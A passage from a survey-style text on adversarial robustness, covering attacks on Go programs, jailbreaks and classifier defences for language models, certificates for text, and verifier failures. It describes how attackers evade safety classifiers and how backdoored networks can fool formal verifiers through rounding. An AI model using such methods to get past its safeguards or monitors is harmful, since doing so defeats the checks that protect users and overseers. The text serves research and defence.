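| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule and the last two for KataGo without it. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still won most of the games. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way.

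The adversary loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attack therefore didn't simply produce a better Go player than KataGo.

People can also copy the strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Others have since used the same kind of attack on several more Go programs.

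The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either program. The weakness is therefore common to many Go programs, but an attacker may need to adapt to each one.

A match in July 2026 shows how unusual these human wins are. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after starting each game with two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Many people in the Go world had thought that winning even one game would be a success for Shin. He needed the two-stone head start to win by ordinary means, with cautious play based on territory, whereas a much weaker player could use the exploit to win from nine stones behind.

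### Three defences for Go programs

After the first attack, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

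Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. They wanted a program that doesn't make losing blunders a person would avoid, that takes a lot of computation to attack, and that can overcome its weaknesses with extra search. They trained new adversaries against three defences:

- **Training on attack positions.** This is the method KataGo's developer used, with more positions and more training than in the version from May 2023.
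- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. In the defence rounds, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.
- **A different network design.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which may learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe and then misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch to see if it would avoid this mistake.

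The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence. The last column gives the adversary's training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
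| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

Each defence had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But none of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries, which nearly always found another version of the ring attack.

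The exception is the adversary in the first row, which found a new weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needs to capture a stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position makes the recapture illegal, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still makes the mistake. More search fixes this weakness more easily than the one the ring attack exploits.

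The vision transformer result is good evidence that convolutions aren't the cause of the vulnerability. With 32,768 visits, the transformer reached roughly the level of the best human players. It lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

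KataGo's developer gave a plausible explanation in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Fights around a ring can differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, the empty points inside it, and the safety of the stones it surrounds, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. Each adversary probably finds one or two of the many remaining mistakes and has no incentive to find others.

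This resembles adversarial training on images, where each round of training fixes some errors and leaves others. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training KataGo against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it robust. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

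Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two. On 24 games from the original ring attack, their measure of how often the attack would succeed was 23.9% for this network and 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. But these games came from attacks on a different program, and an adversary trained against the new network would be a much harder test, as the results for KataGo show.

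The weakness was still well known among players in 2026. In August, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play very badly. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that this works even when the program has a nine-stone handicap in its favor. A test of a current version of KataGo would be stronger evidence than his remark.

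### Why attacks on language models are harder to define

For image classifiers, robust accuracy requires a set S of allowed changes and a right answer that stays the same throughout S. Both are hard to specify for a chatbot.

Text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as PGD changes a pixel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10^47 ways to add ten tokens to the end of a prompt, far too many to check. Searching such a set is hard, so a failed attack may be even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used stronger attacks with full access to the model, and the robustness of most of the defences it tested fell to nearly 0%.

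Changes to text also don't need to be small. A request for dangerous instructions is still dangerous if the attacker rewrites every word. The relevant set S is therefore something like "every way to phrase the same request", and nobody knows how to write this as a list of constraints for a verifier. Researchers often study a much smaller set, such as the original prompt with a limited number of extra tokens.

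It is also hard to decide whether an answer is wrong. Image datasets come with labels, but a chatbot can refuse or comply in many ways. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly avoided this problem by training language models as classifiers, for example to detect spam. For open-ended harmful requests, they had GPT-4o judge whether the model had answered.

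A judge that is accurate on average may not be accurate enough for a worst-case test. Suppose it mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who tries 500 prompts and keeps the best result would then seem to succeed more than 99% of the time against a model that always refuses. A judge that misses harmful answers makes attacks seem less successful than they are. Chatbots' answers are also partly random, so Jones and colleagues used a probability for each prompt in their forecasts of rare failures.

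### What larger models and more reasoning buy

Howe and colleagues tested models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Their automated attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to each text. They counted only examples that the model had handled correctly before the attack, which separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. When the models classified film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion weights. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the models had to pick the longer of two words, size made no clear difference.

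The results were more consistent for chatbots that already had safety training, with larger ones resisting more attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. In their own adversarial training experiments, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

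They also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from additional computation. At every model size they studied, the attack succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. For example, if the computation an attacker needs grows as the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses 100 times as much for adversarial training forces the attacker to use only ten times as much to keep the same success rate.

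The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. If this continues, very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. But this is an extrapolation from models much smaller than the best current ones, and most of the experiments used simple classification tasks. The defender also has to resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as the experiments with KataGo show.

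Developers can also let a model use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, can be given longer to reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They found that more reasoning improved robustness to a variety of attacks. In many cases the share of successful attempts approached zero, even without adversarial training for these tasks, but there were important exceptions where more reasoning didn't help.

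Later work suggests two conditions for this benefit. First, the model must already be fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped more when the model had trained on attacked data, and that differences in model size didn't explain this. The proposed reason is that a model can more easily reason its way to a safe answer if the parts of the attack resemble its training data.

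Some of KataGo's results fit this pattern. Increasing an undefended KataGo's search almost 250-fold, from 4,096 visits to a million, lowered the original adversary's win rate only from 97% to 82%. After KataGo had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, an eightfold increase in search, from 512 visits to 4,096, lowered a new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two adversaries were different and another one still won 42% of its games against the nine-round version at 65,536 visits.

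The second condition is that the attacker can't see the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when the intermediate steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places for harmful information to appear. If each page of reasoning had a 1% chance of containing some, 50 pages would have a 39% chance, even if the final answer were always a refusal.

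### Classifiers that guard a language model

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and add other networks that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts with a "constitution", a written description of which kinds of content are harmful or acceptable. The developers use this to generate many artificial examples, and train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. They also use large collections of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new training data.

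The output classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. It catches many attacks that get past the model's own training, because the harmful information still has to appear in the answer. The input classifier helps block attempts to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic tested the system with thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people tried to break it. The tests focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on many different harmful requests. These jailbreaks matter most when a dangerous project requires answers to many questions. Resisting them is a weaker requirement than robust accuracy, because a system could resist every universal jailbreak and still answer some harmful requests.

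False alarms are a major drawback of using classifiers to block harmful requests, because such requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, but this would also make the classifier easier to evade.

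Running the classifiers takes computation too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor system, which first runs a check that needs little computation and uses a larger classifier only on the conversations this check flags. Suppose the larger classifier adds 50% to the computation for each conversation it runs on, while the first check adds 1% to every conversation and flags 5% of them. The average added computation is then 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.5%.

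The drawback is that the larger classifier can't stop anything the first check misses. The first check therefore needs to flag conversations readily, which is acceptable because a false alarm at this stage only causes a second check. The new system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the language model's internal values. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer with a disguised meaning can look harmless on its own.

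*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that its system protects robustly against universal jailbreaks, with few enough false alarms and little enough computation for everyday use. The system is the most practical of the language-model defences discussed here. But the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks that failed, so it has the same weakness as empirical robust accuracy. The paper lists better resistance to disguised text as future work.

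The attacker also has the advantage of moving after the defender. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that AI agents read, found that the two most robust defences limit where an agent's instructions to its tools can come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

### Certificates for text

A simple method called erase-and-check can prove that a safety filter will catch certain altered prompts. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) starts with any filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, the system does the following:

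1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful prompt, and an attacker adds 15 tokens to it. If d is 20, one of the versions is exactly the original prompt, so the system blocks the attacked prompt. The proof holds whatever the 15 tokens are and however the filter works. The share of harmful prompts with a certificate is therefore at least the share that the filter catches without an attack. Each certificate covers up to d added tokens, and the user chooses d.

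With a larger d, the system has to run the filter more often, and each run is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If each of 21 runs had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the system would block about 10% of safe prompts. In practice the versions of a prompt are similar, so the mistakes are not independent, but accuracy on safe prompts did fall as d increased.

The number of runs grows much faster if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. The table gives the number of versions to check for a prompt of 100 tokens when d is 20.

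| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

The scattered case is hopeless at this length, and the method can then cover only a few added tokens.

Randomized smoothing uses random sampling to avoid checking every version. For text, the system can randomly delete, mask or replace tokens and count how often a filter flags the resulting copies. Chen and colleagues showed how to calculate the certificate by treating it as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pick items with a certain total weight at the lowest total price.

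Each possible noisy copy has one probability when the system starts from the original prompt and another when it starts from the attacked prompt. If the filter flagged at least 80% of copies of the original, the worst possible filter flags a set of copies whose total probability is at least 80% under the original prompt and as low as possible under the attacked prompt. That lowest total is the smallest share of copies that the filter could flag after the attack.

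For example, suppose there are only four possible copies:

| Copy | Probability from original | Probability from attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

If the filter can give scores between 0 and 1, the worst case is a score of 1 for A and B and 0.5 for C. The weights then add up to 80%, and the price is 10% + 20% + 15% = 45%, which is below one half, so there is no certificate for a majority vote. If the filter can only answer yes or no, it can't flag half of C. The lowest price is then 60%, for A, B and C together, so the majority can't change. Knowing that the filter gives yes-or-no answers therefore allows a better certificate. Real prompts have far too many possible copies to list, so Chen and colleagues worked out how to handle them in groups for two kinds of noise.

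The number of altered tokens that smoothing can protect against depends on how much text the noise removes. If each copy keeps a word with probability 10%, the chance that a copy contains none of k altered words is 0.9^k. This is 53% for six words and 48% for seven. Without more information about the filter, a majority vote is therefore safe against at most six altered words, even if the filter flags every copy of the original prompt. Howe and colleagues' attacks added 10 or 25 tokens. Protecting against 25 would require deleting more than 97% of the text, leaving one or two words of a 50-word prompt.

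A safety filter could use a lower threshold than a majority vote. If the system blocked a prompt whenever the filter flagged at least 5% of the copies, the same calculation would allow up to 28 altered words. But the system would also block any safe prompt for which at least 5% of the copies looked harmful. This could happen often, because a few words out of context can suggest something dangerous.

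These certificates cover only prompts that are close to a harmful prompt the filter already recognises. They don't cover a complete rewrite, or a harmful project that the attacker splits into innocent-looking questions. They also don't guarantee that the language model's answer is harmless. If a filter misses 1% of plainly worded harmful prompts, erase-and-check could have a certified accuracy of 99% on them for any d. An attacker who can reword a request freely might still need only about 100 attempts to find a version that the filter misses.

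## From a proof about the network to a claim about the deployed system

A verifier's proof is about a mathematical function. Suppose a carmaker wants to claim that its cars won't miss stop signs, and has a proof that its network gives the right answer for every change of up to 2/255 to a set of test photographs. The proof supports the claim only if several other things hold:

1. The verifier has no bugs that make it accept false properties.
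2. The car's computer calculates the same function that the verifier analysed.
3. The proof covers the images that the camera will actually record.
4. Right answers from the network are enough to make the car behave safely.

Road tests check all four together, but only in the situations that the testers try. The proof about the network checks none of them.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10^20. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first, then adding 2020, gives 2020.

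Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to refute claims made by MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For each image, they took these steps:

1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust on it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that comes closest to altering the answer.
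3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel value until rounding tips the network into a wrong answer.

One test used 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five standard programs for calculating a convolution. In 82 of the 320 combinations, it found an adversarial example inside a region that the verifier had certified as safe. One program, which gains speed by rounding less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. The weights were the same in every program, so a proof that holds for one program may fail for another.

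These images were deliberately borderline. CROWN, which uses looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. But Jia and Rinard could get false certificates from CROWN too when they could choose the network's design and weights.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network in which one neuron adds and subtracts a huge number. The deployed network kept a small signal that the verifier's calculation lost. MIPVerify wrongly certified the network as safe in all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three solvers.

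Zombori and colleagues then attached this network to a digit classifier as a backdoor. It switches on when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests would never trigger it. An attacker can avoid suspiciously large weights by spreading them over several layers. For example, a factor of 2^54 spread over 20 layers is only about 6.5 per layer. Tiny random changes to the weights disabled this backdoor, though they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

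Lipschitz certificates usually understate robustness, so it was less clear whether rounding could make them false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none for test images at the usual ℓ2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

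Murray then added a million to every value in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it out in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the computer loses any finer detail. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

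Rounding is therefore a small worry for developers who trained the network themselves in the ordinary way, but a serious one for anyone using a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier. Murray also describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that switch on, without any special input, when the network runs on a computer that adds numbers in a certain order or stores them with a certain precision.

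Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin:

margin > Lε + E

Here L is the Lipschitz constant for the margin, and E is a proved limit on how much rounding can change the margin anywhere in the ball. A slower version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measured difference to reduce E. The table gives certified accuracy for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
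|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The method loses nothing in 64-bit arithmetic but can't certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem because low precision is commonly used to save computation. ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, certified only 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images in its 32-bit mode. Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic.

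### Bugs in verifiers

Murray had a computer check the proofs behind his method, but these results came from separate Python code without such a proof. Verifiers are large programs too, and a bug that makes one accept false properties can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, looked for such bugs by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 planted errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts could find. Any verifier that declares that a region containing one of these errors is safe must have a bug.

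Three well-known verifiers failed. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs for some networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools used the same software library, which treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. The library's developers have fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

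The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which classified 19 of 20 planted regions as safe on two vision transformers. It had also reported proofs for every vision transformer problem in that year's verification competition, and these turned out to be unsound. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's unconfirmed transformer proofs from 2026.

Ladner and colleagues count 94 NeuralSAT results in the 2026 competition that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from PyRAT. The competition now includes 100 problems with known answers, which the benchmark's designer made by turning logic formulas into networks. The organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the allowed region. Under the old rule, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

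Counterexamples are easy to check, but when a verifier reports "proved", users currently have to trust it. It would be better if the verifier wrote out its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. The organisers list this as a long-term goal.

### Changes that a camera meets

Even a flawless proof covers only the changes in its specification. When a car's camera moves, almost every pixel changes in a coordinated way. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movement inside a room, but only turns of 0.00025 degrees or movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

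The regions are this small partly because of how the benchmark describes them. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, then lets every pixel vary independently between those limits. The verifier has to prove that the network is right on every image in the resulting box, which includes the real images and a vast number that no movement of the camera could produce.

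Another benchmark uses a generative network to slant handwritten digits and feeds the resulting images to the classifier. The verifier analyses the two as one network whose input describes the slant. This covers large, realistic changes with few input variables, but the proof holds only for images the generator can make, so it doesn't apply to real slanted digits that look different.

It is also easy to write a property that omits an important failure. In one object detection benchmark, a result counts as proved if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object. Such a proof rules out changes that hide the object, but not ones that make the network report a second object that isn't there.

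### Traffic signs in the laboratory and on the road

A robustness result for a network may not hold for a car that uses it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers are easy to see, so they fall outside the small pixel changes that robustness proofs usually cover.

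These tests used a classifier, but a car first has to find the sign in a whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a study in which the stop-sign stickers did not fool leading object detectors. Its own attack puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera lens, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

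Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They recreated three published attacks that hide signs and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available networks and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars.

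The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car, with three drives for each. In 28 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on networks other than the ones used to design the attacks. The original figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest figure, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with 18.9% fooled a car in all three drives.

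The cars' memory probably explains part of the difference. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

Suppose a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a sign with 90% probability each time must work all ten times, so it succeeds 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign with only 10% probability each time needs to work just once, so it succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

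Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the hiding attacks also failed on the one car without memory. The stickers probably didn't carry over to that car's unfamiliar network. The tests also covered only sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour. An attacker who had studied a particular car might do much better.

Newer evidence supports the idea that false signs are the easier attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), commercial cars displayed a false speed limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs. Many attacks still haven't been tested realistically. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, reports success with printed signs in front of a camera, but they were on A4 paper, which made them much smaller than real signs.

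The system around a network can therefore make some failures rarer and others more common, and a proof about single images would not cover either effect. For example, a car that remembers signs is safer against stickers that hide a stop sign, but it keeps showing a false sign after a single mistake.

### When the network steers

If a network steers a car, each answer changes the car's position and so affects the next input. Engineers use reachability analysis to prove things about this kind of feedback loop:

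1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs for all states in the set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat, and check that no set contains an unsafe state.

Each set has to be slightly too large, because exact sets quickly become too complicated to calculate. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the errors can build up.

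Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and the network's steering moves the car by u, which is about −0.5x, at each step. The next position is x + u. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, u lies between about −0.5 and 0.5. The steering brings the car closer to the centre, but an analysis that treats x and u as independent only puts the next position within about 1.5 metres, and this bound grows by half at every step.

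Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the connection between x and u. If a verifier proves that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5x, a bound of r metres becomes 0.5r + 0.05 at the next step.

| Step | Bound if x and u are independent | Bound with the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 | 2.25 m | 0.325 m |
| 3 | 3.4 m | 0.21 m |
| 10 | 58 m | 0.10 m |

After ten steps, the loose analysis can't show that the car is still on the road, while the tighter one shows that it is within about 10 centimetres of the centre.

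The tighter analysis could have stopped after one step. It shows that a car within 1 metre of the centre will be within 0.55 metres at the next step, so the car can never leave the 1-metre region. This property, called forward invariance, gives a guarantee for unlimited time without a long chain of widening bounds.

For more complicated systems, developers can train a second network, called a safety certificate, to mark out such a region. A verifier then has to prove that every state in the region is safe and that the system never leaves it. The 12 control problems that α,β-CROWN solved in the 2026 competition have this form. Their designers combined the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one network, which lets ordinary verifiers analyse the whole loop.

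In these problems, the state is only a few numbers and the equations of motion are known. A car that steers by camera has thousands of inputs, and no simple equation gives the picture the camera will record from each position.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of proof to much more capable AI systems. The plan has three parts:

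- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The lane-keeping example has simple versions of all three. The world model is the equation for the next position, the specification is to stay within 1 metre, and the proof is the calculation that 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 is less than 1. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide such evidence, as they do for critical infrastructure. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach.

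The biggest objection is that nobody can prove the world model is right. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, predictions would need accurate data about the current state of the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this point about biology. The functions of much of our RNA are still unknown, and the speaker thinks some proposals require modelling that is wildly beyond current science.

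We can put the objection in numbers. The chance of harm is at most

(chance of harm if the world model is right) + (chance that the world model is wrong)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total is only known to be below about 1%. Making the proof stronger doesn't help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model.

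One reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as the possibilities it allows include what really happens. In the lane example, suppose wind can push the car by up to 0.2 metres at each step. The bound after one step is then 0.75 metres, and the proof holds for any wind within that limit. If the wind can push the car by up to 0.6 metres, the bound is 1.15 metres and the proof fails. A more cautious model therefore makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to prove, and somebody still has to justify the limit on the wind.

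This reply works well for machines with few moving parts and well-understood physics. It is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to people or designs molecules, because a model loose enough to cover everything that might happen would probably also include harmful outcomes.

Another response is to prove things about software, which has an exact definition. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that analyses a network trained to add numbers, writes a Python program that does the same thing, and proves the program correct for all numbers. The proof needs no model of the outside world. The speaker calls this a toy example, but wants it to be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell drugs without them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software,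 but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because AI systems limited to writing verified software would be uncompetitive.

Supporters also argue that the slow spread of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future, because AI is making mathematical work easier. Murray, for example, developed the computer-checked proofs in his paper with Claude Code and ChatGPT, while he checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. The computer could confirm that each step followed, but a person had to decide whether the theorem was about the right thing. Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes one obstacle to guaranteed safe AI, but leaves the harder problem of knowing whether the model and specification match the world.

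### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify an ε or a minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require proof, so a developer can rely on testing.

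The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update the rules for those sectors.

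ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state a property and the range of inputs for which it should hold. The standard is voluntary, so it matters mainly when a customer, contract or regulator requires it.

Aviation guidance is more detailed about the network itself. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the trained network is stable and robust across them. The agency accepts formal methods, alongside testing, as a way to provide this evidence. In 2023 the agency and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published a study of how proofs could help, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing.
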